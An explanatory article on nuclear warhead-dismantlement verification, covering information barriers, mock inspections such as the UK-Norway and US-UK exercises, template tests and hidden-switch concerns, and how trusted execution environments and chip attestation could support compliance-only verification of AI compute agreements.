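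In the autumn of 2012 the partners took the barrier to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured plutonium samples with various isotopic ratios, each weighing hundreds of grams. Inspectors from Euratom, the European body that checks civilian nuclear material, were present. Based on the results, the engineers changed the barrier to make its calculations more accurate. In 2014 they tested the new method on internationally recognised reference samples, which also had a useful range of ratios, and used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail an item under laboratory conditions. The 2015 paper does not give these rates.

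The partners also published the algorithm, which let other scientists look for faults. In *Investigating the method of UK-Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) reanalysed plutonium data from the barrier's development. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the software fits peaks to the gamma spectrum, and they thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also examined how other radioactive sources could spoil the result, which matters because a cheat could place such a source deliberately. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) tried the algorithm on spent reactor fuel, which contains many other isotopes that interfere with the measurement. It mostly agreed with an established analysis program, though some results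 differed, partly because of those isotopes. The method therefore seems basically sound but sensitive to its surroundings, which an inspector in someone else's weapons plant can do little to control.

### What a red light means

Everyone knows the correct result for a reference sample in advance. Norway and the United Kingdom considered it more important, and harder, to interpret a result for an item whose ratio is unknown. In the first version, a red light meant that there was too little of the declared material or none at all. In the plutonium version, it could also mean that the ratio was below the threshold. Heavy shielding, stray radiation, a fault or random variation in the counts could also produce a red light.

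Error rates from a laboratory would be of limited use on their own, because the share of red lights that are false alarms also depends on how rare fakes are. Suppose, for illustration, that a barrier wrongly fails 2 per cent of genuine items and correctly fails 95 per cent of fakes, and that one container in a hundred is a fake. Of 1,000 containers, 10 would be fakes, and 9 or 10 of those would fail. About 20 of the 990 genuine items would also fail, so roughly two red lights in three would be false alarms.

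If the errors were random, measuring every failed item again would make it much easier to tell genuine items from fakes. On average, fewer than one genuine item would fail twice, compared with nine fakes. But some errors would recur. A thick container weakens the signal every time, and an item whose true ratio is exactly at the threshold would fail about half of all measurements. The inspected party might know that this caused the failure but be unable to prove it without revealing the ratio. The inspector could not check the explanation because the barrier would have deleted the data.

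American and British scientists had used a less rigid scheme in June 2005, when they jointly measured secret and non-secret objects at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They compared each object's measurements with several possible declarations and judged each comparison consistent, inconsistent, or impossible to judge. A barrier with two lights has to show red for both "inconsistent" and "cannot tell". A third light would release slightly more information, but an honest country would no longer look like a cheat when a measurement was inconclusive. Designers of data-centre monitoring that reports only "pass" or "fail" would also have to decide whether to add a third result.

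Norway and the United Kingdom stress that their barrier is a research tool and that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. They learned about some of those factors by holding mock inspections.

### Torland and Luvania

All three exercises used the same fictional scenario. The Kingdom of Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin-class bombs. It invited the Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to follow one bomb through dismantlement until its core was in a monitored store. In December 2008 the Luvanian inspectors, played by the British, visited Torland's plant and negotiated what they would be allowed to do. They returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that studies verification, observed.

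Managed access consisted of many small controls. The inspectors handed over their phones and watches and passed through a metal detector. Guards escorted them, and covers hid anything they were not supposed to see. The inspectors took their notes on numbered notepads, which Torland's staff collected and read before releasing them. Torland supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. Outside that area, the inspectors had an office where they could use their own computers.

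The inspectors' main task was to maintain a chain of custody, meaning an unbroken record that the item leaving each stage was the one that had entered it. They first used gamma and neutron detectors to search the rooms for hidden radioactive material, then sealed places where someone might move material in or out. They made each seal unique with glitter set at random in glue, photographed the pattern, and later flicked between old and new photos on a screen to spot any change. The method worked well, but it was slow, some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal.

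Four times during the process, the barrier measured the container that was supposed to hold the core and showed green each time. The inspectors checked all the other containers with ordinary detectors, because those containers were supposed to hold nothing radioactive and so had no secret signal to protect.

Both teams finished highly confident that they had met their obligations, but the evidence for this was weaker than their confidence suggests. The teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment. Some of the covered objects could have hidden a radioactive source or a shielded box for removing material. Inspectors at times outnumbered Torland staff, and some had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. The players also noticed moments when Torland could have diverted material, although it could not have planned on them.

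Most importantly, nothing the inspectors did could show that the object was an Odin bomb. Verification specialists call this the initialisation problem. Torland provided some documents with serial numbers and dates, and let a few inspectors see the bomb's outer casing, but a country determined to cheat could forge the documents and imitate the casing. The barrier also could not have tested the mass of the core, because inspectors can confirm only what the other side has declared, and Torland had not declared a mass.

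The team playing Torland also learned that several answers that are harmless separately may reveal a secret when combined. Norway and the United Kingdom therefore suggest that the inspected party agree to requests only in principle until it has seen all of them. Inspectors of a data centre might receive thousands of pass-or-fail answers a year, so the operator would have to consider what those answers revealed together.

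### Seventy-five minutes in the storage building

The 2009 exercise took place at a site with little real security. For the December 2010 exercise, the planners moved to AWE, set up a mock storage building in a low-security area, and reversed the roles, so that the British played Torland and the Norwegians played the Luvanian inspectors. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* describes this exercise. The planners told the Torland team to put security first, to act as if they had no experience of inspections, and to respond to requests rather than offer help. The planners expected this to cause friction.

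The inspectors hoped for floor plans, a full briefing and access to every relevant area. Torland refused to release any plans because it considered the layout part of the site's physical security. It did not allow satellite positioning readings, and it would not say where it stored its bombs over the long term or how it moved them. The inspectors also asked to see all ten bombs to confirm the declared number. Torland instead allowed two visits to one building, which held a single container. Each visit was limited to 75 minutes and four inspectors. Torland set these limits mainly because of explosives and radiation rules, but also because short visits by small groups were easier to manage.

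The two sides also meant different things by "facility". The inspectors thought their 75 minutes applied to the room with the container, but Torland counted the whole building, including the area where everyone had to change into protective clothing. Changing took up a good part of each visit.

Inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways, away from the walls and the container. They could not look into adjoining areas, so they could not tell whether material could be taken out another way. They left with a general idea of the building but did not know how the work there fitted into the rest of the dismantlement.

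They were also supposed to plan how a radiation detector with an information barrier could be used there later. A barrier's light depends on any radiation that reaches the detector, so a source hidden behind a wall could imitate a weapon. An unusual container could also change the signal. In 2009 the inspectors had searched the rooms before measuring anything. In 2010 Torland would not describe how the container was built, and it worried that even a background radiation reading might reveal other activities in the building. It proposed leaving these questions to later technical talks. The inspectors therefore could not rule out that Torland could spoof a future measurement, however well the barrier worked.

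The seals caused a similar problem. Torland supplied them, and the inspectors picked two sets at random, one to take apart and one to use. Both sides were supposed to keep the second set in view until staff applied it, but both lost sight of it at times.

The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. The UK-Norway Initiative concludes that a cooperative inspected party makes inspections easier and raises confidence. That is plausible, but the planners had changed the site, the security rules, the players and Torland's attitude, so the exercises cannot show how much each change contributed. Friendliness may also have made the 2009 team more confident than its evidence justified.

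### Trust and confidence

In December 2011 the UK and Norway discussed their results in London with the United States and 12 states without nuclear weapons. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop* says the delegates widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development. They also discussed how much confidence would be enough, since inspectors could never reach 100 per cent, but did not settle on an answer.

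To study this, the partners and King's College London began running exercises with students in 2013. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) drew on six of them, whose participants came from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. There had been eight exercises by November 2016, according to *Disarmament Verification* (Reistad, 2016).

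The King's researchers define confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a belief about the other side's intentions. A state can have either without the other. For example, it may trust another state completely but have no means of noticing if that state cheats. Norway and the United Kingdom want verification to produce high confidence whatever the level of trust, and they warn that inspectors who get to know their counterparts may confuse trust with confidence.

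In the students' scenario, inspectors visited a dismantlement plant after a break in the chain of custody. They had no way to observe afterwards what had happened during the break, so they had to discuss its causes with the plant's representatives and decide whether to accept the explanation. The researchers collected the students' reactions through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation.

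Bowen and colleagues published the findings in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018). According to Brunts's (2020) review, they found that trust had a "subtle but powerful role" and that treating verification as purely technical would be dangerous. But the students had no country's security at stake, and the researchers call for more work on hostile relationships and deception. Brunts expects trust to matter much more in those conditions. The exercises show that people fill gaps in the evidence with their opinion of the other side, but not how professional inspectors from rival states would do so.

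### Two allies fall out over authentication

While it was working with Norway, Britain was also rehearsing inspections with the United States. A 1958 agreement lets these two countries exchange secret information about nuclear weapons, so if a protective method failed, the secret would reach only people permitted to receive it. Unlike Britain and Norway, they could therefore test methods on real warheads, which they first did together in 2001.

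Their earlier exercises had shown how awkward managed access can be. When American visitors came to Burghfield, a British warhead plant, in 2002, selected staff answered their questions freely without revealing anything sensitive. At the American plant, Pantex, in 2006, staff read out prepared answers, and the British visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real employees. In a 2008 exercise, a physicist did the information barrier's job by hand.

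The largest exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the Americans played a country called Tachonia and the British played one called Avalonia. Tachonia negotiated equipment and procedures with Avalonia, then sent inspectors to Burghfield in November 2011 to watch the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. The warhead was a detailed mock-up with imitation high explosive and real fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The work took place inside what the teams called a "room within a room", a controlled boundary formed by cameras, seals, tamper-revealing panels and radiation detectors.

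The boundary was necessary because measurements alone cannot easily prove dismantlement, which the two countries define as separating the fissile material from the high explosive. An inspector can confirm fairly easily that the fissile-material container holds some fissile material. Showing that the explosives container holds none is harder, because shielding could hide it. The hardest task is to show that all the fissile material went where it should. With existing methods, inspectors have to agree on every other place it could be and then search them all. An information barrier on one container cannot solve this completeness problem.

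The teams disagreed over who was entitled to check the equipment. In Hauck and Russell's account, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors regarded authentication as their own business and did not expect to explain why they wanted a particular test or rejected a particular device. The inspected side expected an equal say, because a badly handled check could lead the inspectors to declare wrongly that they could not verify the dismantlement. The inspectors found its requests for reasons intrusive and controlling. When the inspectors refused to give reasons, the inspected side began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

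Both sides behaved reasonably. Explaining every test in advance would help a potential cheat prepare, but the inspected party needs to be able to question the tests to defend itself against a mistaken accusation. The dispute arose in an exercise between close allies who had permission to share secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration still considers it technically feasible to monitor warheads and their dismantlement, but it lists the conflict between certification and authentication among the main results of the exercise.

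## Why neither side could trust the electronics

Even if both sides agree on who may test a barrier, they may still not know what the tests can find. In the early 2000s, American officials showed Russian visitors a green light to confirm that weapon components the visitors could not examine were real. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, one visitor said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

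### The hidden switch

The inspector's complaint is known as the hidden-switch problem. A hidden switch is a concealed feature that makes the machine show "pass" whenever the inspected party wants. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) defines authentication partly as assurance that no such feature exists. The switch could be a few lines of software or some extra circuitry on a chip. A radio signal, an unusual order of button presses, or a weak radioactive source packed in the container with a fake warhead might turn it on. Tests on known items would not reveal it, because the inspected party would leave it off during those tests. An inspector with an ordinary detector could look at the spectrum and notice something odd, but an information barrier hides the spectrum and any signs of cheating in it.

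The inspected party worries that the machine could leak secrets through side channels, which are routes the party doesn't know about. A malfunction could create one even if nobody meant to cheat.

Taking the machine apart to check it causes problems both before and after the measurement. Before the measurement, each side wants to be the last to handle the machine, and the inspected party could add a switch while it has it. Afterwards, the memory may still hold traces of the secret, which is why the British and Norwegian barrier has one module that the inspector may not open. Picking one of several identical copies at random helps, but the inspector never takes apart the copy that measured the warhead.

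Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, treat protecting secrets as the more important of the two requirements and conclude that the inspected party must supply the equipment. Under earlier treaties, inspectors had brought their own radiation detectors. Because the other side now makes the machine, the inspector has to do most of the checking.

That would be manageable if the machine were simple. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, compared the computers in the main prototypes:

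| System | Origin | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, from the late 1980s | Intel 186 and programmable logic | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| AMS/IB | American laboratories, shown to Russia in 2000 | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS, Windows |
| NG-AMS | American laboratories, 2005–2008 | x86 for the data, 8051 for the barrier | 12 MHz for the barrier | Windows XP for the data, custom for the barrier |
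| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories, 1999–2001 | 586 | Not given | ROM-DOS |
| NG-TRIS | Sandia, completed in 2011 | AMD 586 and programmable logic | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UK-Norway | Britain and Norway, from 2007 | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX | Princeton University, 2015 | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | Princeton, 2019 | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe built-in software |

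Most of the designers wanted simplicity, but Kütt and Glaser think few achieved it. NG-AMS had a very simple barrier, but the computer behind it ran Windows XP, which has many places to hide a switch. Princeton's own first attempt, the IBX, had the fastest processor of all. Its software was open, but the processor and circuit board were proprietary. Clock speed and operating system are only rough guides, since a switch could be tiny, but they do indicate how much an inspector would have to examine. Processors of the early 1990s already had millions of transistors, and current ones, including AI chips, have billions.

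### Templates and Sandia's TRIS

The machine can be simplified by using a template test, which only compares two measurements, instead of an attribute test, which has to calculate physical quantities such as plutonium mass. A template test can therefore use a cheap sodium-iodide detector, which blurs nearby energies together, and finish in minutes.

Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, is the best-known example. Since 1994, staff at Pantex, the American warhead plant, had used an earlier Sandia instrument to confirm the identity of pits in sealed containers. A 1997 version for arms control hid the secret data from its display but ran on a laptop that nobody could easily inspect, a problem TRIS was meant to fix.

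TRIS sorts gamma rays into a few broad energy ranges (bins). *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of bins as 16, although Seager and colleagues' original paper gives 17. TRIS measures the background radiation, subtracts it, and compares the count in each bin with the template. The comparison allows for random scatter and for the usual differences in isotopic composition between items of the same type. It produces a single score for the overall mismatch, and an item passes if it scores below 4.

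The electronics consist of two identical computers inside a welded steel can. The "red" computer handles the secret data, and the "black" one communicates with the user's keypad and display. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates them, and light signals pass through pinholes in it. Once the red computer holds anything secret, it can send only whole-number codes, and the black computer shows a fixed message for each code.

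The inspector checks for tampering by scanning the can for about ten minutes with an instrument that detects new holes and recognises the random crystal pattern in the welds. To check the software, the inspector enters a number, which each computer combines with its own software to produce a short fingerprint. The fingerprints must match those from an identical machine whose software is known to be correct. A match shows that the right software is present, but a doctored chip could keep a clean copy for the check and run something else.

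TRIS had roughly this kind of gap. In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) report that one programmable chip held data that the software check did not cover. The analyser that recorded the detector's pulses was also outside the protective can. NG-TRIS corrected both problems. Nobody has suggested that the chip concealed anything, but a cheat could have used it to do so.

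### Where the template comes from

Templates seem to distinguish weapons well. Yan and Glaser report that TRIS reliably identified several types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex. In a blind experiment, an instrument from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly distinguished 16 types, though it apparently has no information barrier yet.

*On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) explains why the comparison can be so precise. Attribute thresholds must be broad enough to cover many designs, and both sides must discuss them openly. With a template, the secret values stay inside the machine, so the sides need to agree only on how to compare them. A template could include the dimensions of a weapon's components, which no government would agree to write into a public threshold.

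The weak point is the reference item, often called the "golden warhead". Kane and colleagues suggest measuring weapons at their deployment sites, assuming that at least some weapons there must be real. In *List Mode Inference Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Padilla, Komkov and colleagues (2023) are sceptical. Picking a warhead at random and at short notice might work for land-based missiles that satellites can watch, but bombs, cruise missiles and submarine warheads are easier to move. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the inspected country could have up to six hours' notice, which is long enough to substitute a fake. If the template covers only the pit, the owner would have to take the warhead apart in private and could flatten or shield the pit before anyone measured it, so that later fakes would match the false template.

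A template also has to last for years, whereas an attribute system can erase its measurements within minutes. If the template leaks, it reveals a summary of the weapon's radiation. If somebody replaces it, the machine will pass fakes and fail real warheads. TRIS stored its template on a small memory chip in a steel case and protected it with a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that reveals any later change. Each side supplied a secret random number, and the machine derived the signing key from both, so neither side could forge a signature alone. The machine lost the private half of the key when the power went off. This makes the template hard to alter undetected, but the inspector can never see any part of it. If a data centre kept a similar reference record, the host government could also demand it.

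### A barrier built on an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser tried to solve the electronics problem by using old hardware. Their second prototype, IBX II, runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists and researchers have photographed the chip, reconstructed its full circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so an inspector would know what every part should do. The chip was also designed in the 1970s, before anyone had devised this kind of warhead inspection, so its designers had no reason to build in a way to cheat.

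The team added two circuit cards to the computer. One powers a sodium-iodide detector, and the other turns each detector pulse into a number that represents the gamma ray's energy. The machine takes about 50 microseconds to record a pulse and misses any others that arrive in that time. It sorts the pulses into 256 channels and stops at 262,144 counts. At around 2,000 counts a second, the rate the team expects in a real inspection, a measurement takes two to three minutes. Thorium in welding rods wrapped around the detector produces a known peak for calibrating the energy scale.

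The program then merges the channels into 12 bins and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i, Tᵢ is the template's count in the same bin, and Σ means adding up the results for all 12 bins. Dividing by Tᵢ is necessary because random scatter is larger where more counts are expected. A score of zero, called chi-squared zero, would mean a perfect match.

Here is an invented example with only four bins and 1,000 counts:

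| Bin | Template | Genuine item | Adds to χ² | Fake | Adds to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 412 | 0.36 | 370 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 300 | 291 | 0.27 | 360 | 12.00 |
| 3 | 200 | 205 | 0.13 | 180 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 92 | 0.64 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.40 | 1,000 | 17.25 |

With four bins and a fixed total, a genuine item would score above 16.3 by chance only about once in a thousand measurements. If 16.3 were the threshold, the first item would pass and the second would fail, mostly because of its surplus in bin 2. Larger counts make the test more sensitive. With ten times as many counts in the same proportions, the fake would score 172.5, while genuine items would still average about 3.

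The same sensitivity can cause false alarms, because real warheads of one type differ slightly in age and manufacture. Suppose one bin holds a tenth of IBX II's 262,144 counts. If a genuine warhead differed from the template by 3 per cent in that bin, its score would rise by about 24. The parties would have to negotiate a threshold high enough to tolerate such variation, but a higher threshold would also make cheating easier.

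The 450 test runs were apparently three sets of 150. The first set used sodium-22 and caesium-137 and produced a spectrum almost identical to one from a modern detector system. The second used cobalt-60 as the genuine item, and the average of these runs served as the template. The third added a weak caesium-137 source to the cobalt to represent a fake. The scores for the genuine and fake items formed two clearly separate groups, with an arbitrary threshold of 100. The genuine scores seem to come from the same runs that produced the template, but this would hardly affect them because the template averages 150 runs.

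An Apple IIe can do the arithmetic with about 4,000 bytes of software. The tests are weaker evidence that it can be trusted. An inspector would have to confirm that a chip labelled 6502 is genuine and not a modern imitation with extra circuits. Kütt and Glaser propose checking it with high-resolution X-rays or establishing its age. The two added cards are new, and one includes a commercial power module, so establishing age would not help authenticate them. For testing, the prototype can also save spectra to a floppy disk, which a real barrier must never do.

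Even the time a measurement takes could reveal information about the item. IBX II stops after a fixed number of counts, so it finishes sooner when the item is strongly radioactive. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the machine could wait until an agreed time to show any result.

### Templates on punched cards

Glaser and colleagues then propose keeping the stored template on a punched card, the kind of paper card that early computers used for data. The card has 512 positions, each with or without a hole. The 12 bin values take up 288 of them, filler chosen by the inspected party takes up 208, and the last 16 help the machine detect reading errors.

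The procedure has four steps:

1. The inspected party measures one of its warheads privately and punches the card.
2. The machine reads the card and displays a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, which the inspector writes down.
3. The machine compares the card with a trusted reference warhead, which the inspector might choose from a missile. If they match, both sides accept the card.
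4. At each later inspection, the machine displays the fingerprint again before measuring, and the inspector checks it against the original.

The filler prevents the inspector from guessing the secret. Without it, the inspector could list plausible sets of bin values, calculate the fingerprint of each and look for a match.

The parties can also disclose only part of a card by laying a mask over it, with windows that show some positions and hide the rest. Each bin value is a binary number with 24 digits, so a count below 4,096 has no holes in the first 12 positions. Exposing only those positions proves that the count is below 4,096 without revealing it. Another mask could reveal the whole of bin 11, where most counts come from the thorium used for calibration. Both sides know roughly what count to expect there, so a strange value might expose a radioactive source hidden nearby to upset the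 calibration. If the inspected party agreed to reveal more in later years, the parties would only need to cut a new mask.

Masks would improve on TRIS, whose inspectors had to accept the template as a whole. But a machine still calculates the fingerprint, and one built to cheat could show the recorded fingerprint no matter which card it read. Glaser and colleagues would prefer to identify the card by its physical properties alone. The golden-warhead problem also remains, because a false card would match a false reference item.

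The team tested the comparison on plutonium using 100 repeated measurements of a solid 4.5-kilogram ball, taken at an American nuclear facility in 2017. All scored well below the threshold of 30, which a genuine item should exceed about once in a thousand measurements. These results suggest that false alarms would be rare for a single unchanging object, but they do not show how well the method would detect a plutonium fake.

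### Sandia's machine-learning barrier and its successors

Sandia took almost the opposite approach in 2023. *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, by Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, describes a barrier that runs on commercial systems, which would save the time needed to develop special hardware. The barrier can use data from common gamma detectors, and they report that it identified weapons-grade material with over 90 per cent accuracy.

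The main idea is never to assemble a spectrum at all. In the version that Padilla, Komkov and colleagues describe, the machine keeps four running totals, one each for weapons-grade uranium, weapons-grade plutonium, a combination of the two, and everything else. Every gamma ray adds or subtracts a fixed amount, or weight, from each total according to its energy. The machine then forgets the gamma ray, and the highest total at the end decides the result. This works because the calculation is linear:

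W(x₁ + x₂ + …) = Wx₁ + Wx₂ + …

Here each x is one gamma ray and W is the table of weights. Weighting the gamma rays one at a time gives the same totals as adding them up first and then weighting the sum, but it doesn't create the secret spectrum.

The researchers found the weights by training on tens of thousands of simulated spectra with machine learning. On 5,136 further simulations, this version correctly identified whether an item contained weapons-grade material 83 per cent of the time. Many errors involved uranium enriched to just below 90 per cent, the study's threshold for weapons-grade, which looks nearly the same as uranium just above the threshold. The simulations left out random scatter and changes in background radiation, so real measurements would probably be harder to classify.

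In *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification*, Komkov, Hecht and colleagues (2023) kept more running totals and passed them to a small neural network. Accuracy rose to 86 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for a network given the full spectrum. Hiding the spectrum therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but both networks were wrong more than one time in ten. The team also tried to reconstruct the original spectra from the totals, and human analysts could not identify any of the results. That is encouraging, but a determined state would have better tools and might already know something about the weapon. Komkov and colleagues left a rigorous proof to later work.

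This method limits what a properly working machine stores. It can't stop a rigged machine from recording every pulse, or from showing green regardless of the totals. Padilla, Komkov and colleagues explicitly left certification and authentication for later.

Other Sandia projects address those directly. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (2023), Brotz, Polack and colleagues replace the usual processor with programmable logic, which has fewer unneeded functions for a cheat to exploit. One design would serve many kinds of sensor, so the parties would not have to work out new checks for each. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (2024), Brotz, Polack and colleagues divide the machine between the parties. The inspected party supplies the red hardware, the inspector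 supplies the program that runs on it, and each brings its own black side to receive the answer. This is probably the most direct response yet to the hidden switch, since neither side controls the whole machine. The inspector would still need some assurance that the hardware ran the program faithfully, and the inspected party would need some assurance that the program did not hide secrets in its answers.

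The latest TRIS keeps its red and black computers in separate cases, and its engineers arranged the circuit boards so that inspectors could X-ray them more easily (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024, *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*). In a software prototype by Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024, *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*), the machine encrypts its measurements, and inspectors analyse them later wherever they like without seeing the secret data. Inspectors would still have to be sure that the numbers being encrypted came from the detector.

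The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025) describes a device that goes further by doing without a computer. It compares two objects using a simple counter, and the inspector checks only whether the count stays between two agreed limits.

### Thirty years without an accepted barrier

Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a successful demonstration of a viable information barrier. No system had met both of their conditions at once: the inspected party had to accept measurements of secret items, and the inspector had to be highly confident in the result.

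By that standard they were right, and nothing Sandia has published since changes that. The barrier at Los Alamos measured a real pit, but the Russian visitors could not authenticate the barrier itself. AVNG never measured a secret item. TRIS identified real weapons at an American plant, but no foreign inspector had to trust the result. IBX II has never measured a secret item, and no rival government has examined it.

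The record is better than the verdict suggests, because the demonstrations showed that barriers can produce correct answers and that a government can certify one for use on its own weapon parts. They did not uncover a hidden switch, but they could not rule one out, and no treaty ever forced two governments to decide how much doubt they would accept.

Experience with barriers extends beyond the United States and Russia. Yan and Glaser report that a Chinese weapons institute completed a system in 2011 that, like the American one, tests for six plutonium attributes. They conclude that almost every nuclear-weapon state knows how to design a barrier, but that these states have no common standard. They recommend that the states develop one together and test competing systems on the same agreed object.

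## Chips that report which software they run

Nuclear information barriers were all special projects with no market outside arms control, but their closest AI counterpart began as a commercial product. Chip makers developed trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip, for companies that rent computers in someone else's data centre and want to keep their data from the owner. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that modern processors already include them, as do some AI chips, notably Nvidia's H100.

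An inspector could use the same feature, because the chip's attestation shows which software it has loaded. If both sides know that this software applies an agreed rule and releases only a compliance record, the machine works as an information barrier. Unlike a nuclear barrier, which was a separate box next to the warhead, the chip both does the secret work and reports on it.

### From power-on to signature

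Gloria Z describes the process in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), which the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June. (It gives the views of its author, a fellow there, and not necessarily the institute's.)

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads the firmware, which gets the memory and other devices working. The firmware loads a further program that finds the operating system, and the operating system finally runs the application. Before each stage hands over to the next, the machine measures the next one by computing its hash, a cryptographic fingerprint of the code. It combines each fingerprint with the previous ones:

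m_new = H(m_old, H(c))

Here m is the value in a special register, c is the component about to load, and H is the hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they load. A machine that has loaded a doctored operating system can't reach the correct value by loading clean code afterwards.

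While the software runs, the chip encrypts everything it sends to its external memory, using a key that no program can read. The operator still controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, but the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. Early versions of the technology protected one small, specially written program, but newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can use ordinary software.

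The signature relies on a secret key that the chip maker fuses into each chip at the factory. This key certifies a second key, which signs a report containing the measurement and the firmware version. The report also includes a random number the inspector has just sent, so the operator can't reuse an old report. The inspector checks that the report contains this number, that the certificates lead back to the chip maker, and that the measurement matches the agreed software. An AI chip has its own key and makes its own report, which the main processor can attach.

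A small company's journal app already does this for its users. As jer and extro (2026) explain in *confidential processing*, some users' computers are too weak to run the app's AI model, so the company runs it on rented machines. Before the app sends anything, it checks signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, as well as signed evidence of which software the machine started. It also rejects firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The expected values are part of the open-source app, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version.

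### Putting the rule inside

Attestation identifies the software a chip is running, so the rule has to be built into that software. Gloria Z suggests that the program that answers users' requests could also record some details of each job, including how much computation it used, and regularly add a summary to a log that nobody can alter undetected. It could also pass every request through a safety filter and send suspicious ones to a second protected system for a decision. The inspector would read the program's source code to learn what it logs and use attestations to confirm that the machines run it, without needing to see users' conversations.

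Training could work similarly. Suppose an agreement allowed training runs of up to 10^25 operations. The software would count the operations on every chip in a run. At the end, it would sign a statement that the total was within the limit, together with a cryptographic commitment to the code and data. It would not reveal the exact total.

Counting operations is one of the easier checks. Harder ones would have to establish what a piece of code does, perhaps when its developer has tried to disguise it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a near-term version could give the signed logs to auditors, who would check them by hand. That would produce good evidence, but it would not be an information barrier, because the auditors would see the secrets. To keep the secrets from them, the software could allow only approved types of job,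 scan code and usage data for forbidden ones, or test a developer's specific claim about why a job complies.

The nuclear barriers mainly protected the inspected party's secrets. AI inspectors may have secrets too, such as test questions about biological weapons, or any test a developer could prepare for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how both sides could encrypt their data so that only one agreed program, running on particular hardware, could use it. Both sides would read the program beforehand, and it would release only a result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated such an exchange. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) believes that others could apply this approach at scale today.

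### Services already on sale

Companies already use this technology in private AI services. WhatsApp users can talk to Meta's AI in a private mode (TechRepublic, *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, 2026), and Meta is bringing the private processing system to its AI glasses (Pogorelec, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*, 2026). Google has added lasting memory to its equivalent (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). The Canadian company Cohere has added this protection to a service it already sold to businesses. It also plans to publish all the software that runs the service, so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data (Kerner, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026).

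OpenAI began testing private processing with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a related OpenAI product automates safety reviews so that staff can complete them without seeing the customer's content. This arrangement is close to compliance-only monitoring, although OpenAI sets the rules and receives the results.

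Progress has been quick. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated attested AI services as "near-term", or roughly two to three years away, and found no documentation of one from OpenAI. It attributed the absence to product decisions rather than missing technology, and OpenAI's test two months later supports that view.

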